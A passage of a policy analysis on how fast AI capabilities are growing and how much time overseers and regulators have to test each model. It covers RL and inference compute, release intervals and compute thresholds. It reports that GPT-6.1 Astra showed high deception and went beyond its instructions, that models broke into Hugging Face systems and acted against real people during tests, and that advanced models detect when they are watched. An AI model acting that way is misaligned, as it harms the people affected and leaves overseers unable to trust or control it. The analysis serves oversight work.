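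Anthropic could test the RL explanation by training the same base model with its late-2025 and current RL methods, using equal compute. It would also need to report who or what found the improvements, because AI labor may have produced the better methods. Davidson noted that even a skeptic about AI labor has to accept that research now produces more progress than expected, which also makes a self-sustaining loop more plausible.

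**More inference compute** may account for some of the gain, since the ECI uses each model's best setting. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on a different combined index, but Argon wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000. Earlier cost data suggest that larger inference budgets weren't the main source of progress on METR's tasks, but those data don't cover the newest models. Testing models at several fixed token and spending limits would show how much of the 2026 gain remains when inference doesn't grow.

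**More training compute** is a poor explanation for Anthropic's gains, if METR read the internal data correctly, but it could explain gains at other companies. Google's Argon scored 23 points higher on Artificial Analysis' index than the company's previous model of its class, which was more than seven months older, and Google gave more training compute as one cause.

OpenAI's pre-training loss also began to fall faster in 2026, and METR published an analysis of this on 24 November. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that METR should have considered a simpler explanation. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. When it solved the problem around March, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then use chips it already had for larger runs. This would produce a sharp improvement without much help from AI, and the improvement would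 end once the backlog of research and chips ran out. gw presented this as the default explanation, not as established fact. Developers could settle much of the question by publishing how much FLOP they used for pre-training and RL on each model, with the dates of the runs.

**Tuning to benchmarks** is the hardest explanation to rule out with the published scores. Developers train heavily on coding and other tasks that a program can check, and these are also the easiest tasks to put in a benchmark. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks for a similar reason. The best test would give old and new models problems that developers had never seen, including long projects that experts have to judge by hand. If the acceleration were much smaller on those problems, the index would be overstating progress in the work that matters most for takeoff.

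Kaplan's proposal would provide some of the missing data. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

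## How many months overseers have with each generation

Overseers plan in weeks and months, so the slopes, prices and index scores in this debate are most useful to them when converted to lengths of time. Four simple calculations illustrate the rough range, but they aren't forecasts, because each changes one factor and holds the rest of AI development fixed.

### From compute to months

On Ord's reading of OpenAI's early charts, raising a model's AIME score from 20% to 80% by RL alone takes about 10,000 times more RL compute, or four orders of magnitude. The time needed is:

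years = orders of magnitude needed ÷ orders of magnitude added per year

RL compute that grows tenfold every four months adds three orders of magnitude a year, while fourfold yearly growth adds only 0.6.

| Growth of RL compute | Orders of magnitude needed | Time for the climb |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every four months | 4 | 16 months |
| Fourfold a year | 4 | 6.6 years |
| Fourfold a year, with recipes that double the slope | 2 | 3.3 years |

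The result is most sensitive to how fast RL compute grows. The two rates in the table differ by a factor of five, and outsiders don't know which was closer in 2026. A developer may also slow down partway. If it can raise RL compute tenfold before it matches pre-training compute, as Ord thought in February, the first order of magnitude takes four months and the other three take five years in total.

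Overseers get some warning even in the fast case, because the score rises over several models. If a developer released a model every two months, each would score about 7.5 points higher than the last at the fast rate and 1.5 points higher at the slow rate.

A hundredfold increase in the inference budget produced the same climb on OpenAI's charts, and it requires no training. If a task normally takes 500,000 tokens, the larger budget is 50 million, which costs about $50, and a user can spend that on the day a model comes out. Nobody gets a new generation to test first, so people who tested the model only on the small budget get no warning.

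Here the result depends mostly on whether the model keeps improving over the whole range of compute. Models generally did on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but they hardly improved on medical questions. Developers can afford to use the most compute. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies use their own models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. His guess is offhand, but even a hundredth of that figure would cover the whole range.

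How fast prices fall determines how long most people will be unable to afford the larger budget. If the cost of a fixed ability falls five- to tenfold a year, a hundredfold premium disappears in 2 to 2.9 years. A tester who spends heavily now can therefore see what many people will be able to afford later. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's unreleased model Astra solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science for about $2,000, or $200 a problem, according to MacRumors (2026). At those rates, a similar result would cost $20 to $40 per problem after one year and $2 to $8 after two.

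This calculation depends most on how fast costs fall each year. Gundlach and colleagues' figures for different score bands on GPQA Diamond ranged from 1.7-fold to 31-fold a year. At those rates, a hundredfold premium would take between 16 months and nearly nine years to disappear. Expensive tests are also limited as a forecasting tool, since a stronger model may soon do things that its predecessor couldn't do on any budget.

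Overseers may thus have two or three years to prepare before an ability comes into wide use, but no time before someone first uses it.

If overall progress runs at 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a five-point step takes 4.3 months. At twice that pace it takes 2.1 months, less than the eleven weeks METR spent assessing Anthropic. Five points is a fairly large step, given that o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1 on Anthropic's version of the index.

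| Size of step | Months at 14 points a year | Months at 20 points a year | Months at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 points | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 points | 8.6 | 6.0 | 4.3 |

The middle column is close to the industry's actual pace in the year to November 2026. The choice of step has the largest effect, and the index doesn't show where one generation ends and the next begins. Ten points may be a reasonable step for a risk that grows gradually, but even two could be too coarse for a skill that appears suddenly, like entering the dungeon in the Craftax experiments.

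### How often new models arrive

Release dates are the easiest part of the oversight window to observe. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts the flagship models released by seven developers. They released 8 in 2023, on average 38 days apart, and 24 in 2025, on average 14 days apart. In the first half of 2026 they released 23 more, about one every eight days.

*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives a similar count. Anthropic and OpenAI together released 14 flagship models from the start of 2026 to 22 September, one every 19 days. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more.

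These averages describe the workload of an institute that tests every company's models, but they are a poor guide to how fast any one company replaces its best model. 新智元 calculated that Anthropic's average interval fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. But Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, which are intervals of 57 and 60 days. The average fell because Anthropic released other models in between.

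Not every release is more capable than the last, either. At the start of September, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models to address complaints about cost, data sharing and needless refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Testers still have to check such an update, because a model that refuses fewer requests may also help with more of the dangerous ones, even if its abilities haven't changed.

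*Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) credits the faster releases to an industry worth about $10 billion that builds practice tasks for RL. Human experts design a realistic piece of work and criteria for success, and AI agents increasingly help with each part of the process. The post doesn't measure how much time this saves. But if preparing tasks used to cause much of the delay between models, intervals could keep shrinking even while RL compute grew slowly. That would weaken the link between compute costs and oversight time.

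### The Astra models, from August to November 2026

Astra's release shows how a developer spends the time between finding a dangerous ability and giving the public access to it. OpenAI disclosed an unusual number of dates:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, slowed the release and expanded testing |
| 28 August | Restarted a large RL run that it had paused |
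| 1 September | Announced its conclusion that Astra did have critical hacking ability |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organizations |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra |

The first date comes from Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and the release date comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

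OpenAI took 25 days to get from "we can't rule it out" to a firm answer about one kind of ability, with its own staff and full access to the model, Astra. This was partly because the existing test had become too easy. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of that material in training, so it built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts try the model against well-protected software.

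OpenAI used the delay to correct Astra as well as test it. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop Astra during a task.

Work on later models continued for part of this time. In July, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back larger RL runs for future versions of Astra for longer, but restarted a large one six days before releasing Astra. Outsiders waiting to examine Astra were already falling behind on the next model.

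OpenAI confirmed 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra that it had a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and wouldn't release it. The launch had been planned for October. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the new model was meant to do more complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Those are serious faults in a model intended for that kind of work.

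The announcements about Astra and its successor were 52 days apart. Overseers may have had more or less time than that, because both models existed before the public heard of them. If GPT-6.1 came from the RL run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August, the company finished training it, tested it and rejected it within 31 days.

The cancellation is good evidence that testing can still stop a release, even after a company has planned the launch. But it gained little time, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, about a month after its predecessor's planned release date. Cancelling a release also only keeps the model from the public, so the developer can still study the model or use what it learned from training it.

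OpenAI chose these delays. Compute costs didn't cause any of them, and a competitor was free to choose differently. On 14 August, a week after OpenAI slowed Astra, Anthropic took the position that its most capable models didn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). When one company waits, overseers get more time with that company's models, but the world's best model may still be replaced on schedule.

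### Use inside the company

Anthropic's August report also described "Model 2", which may never be released to the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

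A model like this has no post-release oversight window. Its abilities can still spread, because the data it generates may help train a model the company does release. Gwern had expected developers to use their most expensive reasoning models in much this way.

According to 新智元, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 times as many days as its human researchers in mid-August, counting eight hours of agent work as a day. A model that does so much of a company's research can affect the next generation of models well before its own release, so a safety check just before release comes late.

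OpenAI now tests earlier whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra says this alignment evaluation must be complete before anyone uses the model internally. OpenAI also isolates such models more strictly and monitors everything they do. Testing therefore starts near the beginning of the oversight window, although OpenAI itself still decides whether a model passes.

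Reports from inside Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that the gap between their internal and public models has become a serious problem. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

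An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow more security work.

The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is hard to turn into a number. The gap looks moderate in Anthropic's own figures. The internal model scored about seven points above Fable 5.2 on the company's index, a lead of about three months at Anthropic's recent pace, or five to six months at its earlier one. But a model's lead in particular subjects can be larger than its lead on an index. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

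If companies do keep more models internal, release dates will become misleading. The interval between public models would grow, so overseers would seem to have gained time, while the models companies use for research kept improving at the old pace or faster.

### How long outside testing takes

On 5 November, METR published its verdict on the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and updated Fable and Mythos. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic's best models gain about nine points on the company's index in that time. METR's finding of low risk was therefore reassuring only about models that were no longer Anthropic's best, and its warning about the early-warning threshold would have been much more useful in July.

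METR's May review of the risk from Opus 4.6 also depended on evidence that took time to emerge. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since found the model incapable in important areas and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research.

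In effect, months of public use served as part of the safety case. That worked because Opus 4.6 was not dangerous in this way. It is a poor method for a model that might do great harm soon after release, and it gives outsiders no evidence about a model that stays inside the company.

Testers can also lose weeks to their own problems. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, AI agents acted against real people outside their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after reporting the incident in August, and could resume most work only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Other tests could continue, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed in its critical category for hacking, both came out during the pause, when the suspended tests might have been most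 informative.

Long tests cost less than one might expect. At $1 per million tokens, the 18 billion tokens that AISI may need to run its cybersecurity tasks on one model would cost about $18,000. If each of the 355 attempts used a billion tokens, the total would be $355,000. A government can afford this for an important model, though a small research group might struggle to pay it for every release.

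The time a test takes is harder to reduce with money. An agent that processes 100 tokens a second would need about six days for 50 million tokens. A billion tokens would take it 116 days, roughly twice the interval between Opus models. Real tests may be much quicker, because models read text faster than they write it and several agents can share a task. But when each step depends on the one before, extra money pays for more simultaneous attempts and does little to shorten any one of them.

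Long tasks also take time to prepare. If a task would take a human expert two months, someone has to spend two months on it or accept a rougher estimate, and in two months a better model may be out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

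### What overseers can learn in the time they have

How much overseers can learn about a model in two months depends on who has access to it. Lorica points out that METR's small team at Anthropic didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. A larger team with direct access might have learned more in a month. If the missing access was the main limit, giving the same team twice as long would have helped less.

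Changes in the models are also making each week of testing less informative. According to Mills, the most advanced models detect when people are watching them, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

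Testers therefore need more time, or better access and methods, to be as sure about a new model as they were about the last one. If the interval between models stays at two months while each test becomes less reliable, oversight gets weaker. Slower growth in RL compute could lengthen the interval, but it would not make the tests more reliable.

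## Laws keyed to training compute, and proposals to buy time

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves how long to test a model before releasing it. The European Union and California require some checks by law, and both use training compute to decide which models need them. That made more sense when nearly all of a model's ability came from training. Users can now get much better results from a model by raising its inference budget, which neither law counts.

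### What counts towards the EU threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to add up the compute. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

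The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities before deployment. This covers pre-training, RL training, and generating private training data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. By the same logic, all 16 of R1-Zero's attempts at each problem would count, including the failures.

When counting training compute, developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any separate model that scores attempts. They can also leave out the original training of a model they distill. A small distilled model can therefore have much of the ability of a model above the threshold while its own counted compute stays far below that level. Another exclusion, which the Commission wrote in July 2025, covers research that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans".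 It is unclear how this applies when an AI system runs the experiments and learns from them.

A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly. But RL can do so with far less compute, as it did for R1-Zero with about 4% as much as pre-training. A company that did the same to another developer's model would be well under the limit.

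The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer. The Commission treats all of that developer's later work on a pre-trained base as part of the same model, so further RL adds to the model's compute total but doesn't create a new model. If GPT-6 Astra and its two successors share a base, they may be one model under the guidelines. OpenAI would have to keep assessing the risks, but the threshold would not trigger a new notification for each version.

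If a developer plans to put a model on the EU market, the threshold can give regulators notice months before the model exists. The developer has to estimate the model's training compute before pre-training starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

The rules are less clear for models that stay inside a company. The Act's definition leaves out models used for research and development before they go on the market, but the guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, which the company uses for coding and generating data, could arguably fit either description.

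The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is small given how often the industry releases new flagship models.

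The EU also amended the Act in 2026, postponing deadlines for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers particular uses of AI (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline last updated October 2026). The rules for general-purpose models had already applied since August 2025.

### California's higher threshold

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. The law also singles out large developers, which PolicyRisk describes as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

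SB 53 is about catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists examples such as a model that contributes to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or one that evades its developer's control.

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already be too high to cover many of the best models. If Sam McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's 2026 models refers to the same compute that the statute counts, most of those models aren't frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer because of its larger models.

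The number of models above the threshold is still likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. California's law could end up covering many ordinary models while missing efficient ones at the frontier.

### A model just under the EU threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model that uses 100 billion parameters on each token. Pre-training takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and RL takes 1.5 × 10²⁴, for a total of 9.5 × 10²⁴, which is 5% below the EU threshold. Users normally give the model 500,000 tokens per task but later raise this a hundredfold, to 50 million.

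Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the cost of one task is roughly:

500,000 tokens × 2 × 100 billion = 10¹⁷ FLOP

50 million tokens × 2 × 100 billion = 10¹⁹ FLOP

| Use of compute | FLOP | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| RL training, including all attempts | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| A million customer tasks at the normal budget | 10²³ | No |
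| A million customer tasks at the larger budget | 10²⁵ | No |

The official total stays at 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP however much customers use the model. But if the developer generated about 50,000 answers at the larger budget and trained the model on them, the extra 5 × 10²³ FLOP would bring the total up to the threshold, even though generating the same answers for customers takes just as much computation.

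Under Ord's conversion, a hundredfold increase in inference compute is worth roughly 10 to 100 times more pre-training compute. With the larger inference budget, the model might therefore perform like one trained with 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, but only on tasks where it keeps improving over the whole hundredfold range.

Even the count of training compute is imprecise. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could report 9.5 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true figure was 1.2 × 10²⁵.

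### Why Ord would keep the thresholds

In a more extreme example from Ord, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. At first, people might be able to afford this only for a few important tasks.

He doesn't conclude that regulators should give up on training thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute benefit from longer reasoning too, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold. Extra inference also stops helping at some point, and getting past that point can take a lot of research.

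The best argument for thresholds is that they are an easy way to decide which models to examine first. A developer can calculate training compute before the model exists, while a capability test needs a finished model, good tasks and a large enough budget. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for ability but the most suitable one for now. It can also correct mistakes. Its *General FAQ* explains that a developer can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies, and that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

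Those powers make the EU's threshold easier to defend than California's. Ord notes that the EU could rely more on capability tests under its existing law, while California could not under SB 53. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models also requires developers to take inference compute into account. Europe's main weakness is therefore in finding dangerous models below the threshold, which a unit of 36 people may not do quickly.

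Changing the threshold would help only for a while. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take about 10²⁴ two years later. Regulators could lower the threshold to match, but they would then have to deal with many more models. Ord considers a second, lower threshold of about 10²⁴ FLOP for models trained to use a lot of inference, but warns that this would blur the clear line that makes the current rules work.

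### Three changes for reasoning models

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a change to the rules for each of three problems:

| Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| A model below the threshold can match frontier models by reasoning for longer | Developers declare the largest reasoning budget that customers can set for each call |
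| Tests at one budget miss what the model can do with more | Testers check for dangerous abilities at the largest budget available to customers |
| Auditors can't see a closed model's reasoning, and visible reasoning may not show what led to the answer | Developers log the full reasoning in high-risk uses and show it to auditors on request |

DeepSeek-R1 is the paper's main example of the first problem. Its training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and it matched o1's reported performance. But R1 is also a hard case for the proposed solution, because anyone can download it and run it with any budget, so DeepSeek can't enforce a maximum. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers of such models disclose the information in the model's documentation instead.

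A limit per call is also a poor guide to how many tokens an agent uses, because an agent may call a model hundreds of times during one task. If each call allows 100,000 tokens, 200 calls can use 20 million. A declaration would be more useful if it covered the whole task, including any other agents working on it.

Testing at larger budgets is the most valuable of the three changes. Although it doesn't delay the next model, it gives people earlier warning of abilities that many users can't yet afford. The main drawback is that long tests can use up much of the oversight window.

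Testers should also include smaller budgets, since the highest setting isn't always the best. Regulators would need to agree on how to run such tests. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that outside evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent.

Logging could help investigators after an incident, but Caparelli Piochi accepts that it is useful only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers do not yet know how to ensure that it does.

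### Limiting compute for capabilities research

Better tests help people use the time they have. Other proposals would give them more of it by slowing the development of new models.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on 17 November, sets out a plan to limit the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. Companies would log everything their chips do, sort it into capabilities work and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Capabilities work would include training, experiments, data generation and the internal use of AI for any of these. Research that improved both safety and capability would count as capabilities work.

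In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and the share that serves customers rises from about 20% to 51%. The table shows how such limits might affect a training run that now takes two months. The last column assumes that research depends equally on compute and labor, and that the amount of labor doesn't change.

| Share of compute for capabilities work | Time for the same training run | Pace of research |
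|---|---|---|
| 66% | 2 months | 100% |
| 20% | 6.6 months | 55% |
| 10% | 13 months | 39% |

A company might not delay its next model that long. If final training runs still take only about a tenth of research and development compute, it could keep the next run on schedule by cutting experiments. Overseers would then gain little time with the next model, and the slowdown would affect later models, as the company ran out of tested ideas.

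A limit on the share of compute spent on capabilities also gets looser as companies buy more chips. Cutting that share from 66% to 20% reduces capabilities compute 3.3-fold. If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, its capabilities compute returns to the original amount in about ten months. Progress would still be slower than without the limit, but regulators would have to keep lowering the share to hold capabilities compute constant.

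*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a design that avoids this problem. It recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research and development, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs. It also suggests taxing the use of powerful models if they cause mass unemployment. Dean and Larsen's example would instead more than double the compute that serves customers.

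That shift would help pay for the slowdown, since companies earn money from customers. It would also make existing models cheaper and allow larger inference budgets. Overseers would have longer before the next model arrived, but more people would be using the current one. This is a good trade if the main danger is a rapid series of better models, but not if people can already do serious harm with the current model.

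Verifying a slowdown may be harder than the arithmetic behind it. Dean and Larsen think their basic auditing method isn't strong enough to do this, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 20% could be using 26%.

The Institute for Progress, a US policy group, warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures. It supports having companies move compute to customers or to making AI research safer, but only after automated research crosses a risk threshold.

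### Keeping new models out of AI research

Another option is to make companies wait before they use a new model to develop the next one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do or assist with AI research.

Under the rule, Anthropic's researchers in November 2026 could have used only models from February or earlier, when Claude led hardly any of the company's research by Anthropic's own estimate. The rule would also slow the self-improvement loop, because a new model could not contribute to its successors for nine months.

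The delay has a larger effect when progress is faster. A nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind the newest one if scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise 14 points a year, and 21 points behind if they rise 28. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up research much should therefore expect the rule to impose little burden. By contrast, fixing the share of compute that goes to capabilities gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak, as the AI Futures Project points out, although time is probably more valuable later.

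This rule would give overseers nine months to look for signs that a model might sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. It would do much less about misuse, because the company could still sell the model immediately, and would have more reason to if its own researchers couldn't use it. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, because the public would learn about new abilities before companies used them for AI research.

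Auditors would have to judge which work counts as AI research, which could be difficult when the same coding agents also maintain products. Companies would also want exceptions for testing and safety research, and each would make the rule harder to enforce. Dean and Larsen's logs could help, since they would record which model started each research job.

### How long one country could wait

One objection to both kinds of limit is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. It concludes that the US could gain at most about a year by slowing down on its own, and that an international agreement could gain much more. A slowdown might preserve the lead if companies used the time to protect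 their models from theft.

Companies have a similar problem with one another. A company that delays its models alone may lose its lead, and companies that agree to delay together risk breaking competition law unless they have an antitrust waiver. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and that he wanted outside evaluators and such a waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety.

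The AI Futures Project's team disagrees about whether to slow down sharply now. Some members think it would clearly be good, while others expect little benefit before AI can fully automate coding. They all support a moderate trial, such as reserving 5% to 20% of compute for safety research whose results companies must publish. Auditors could use the trial to learn what access they need before anyone relies on them to enforce a larger slowdown.
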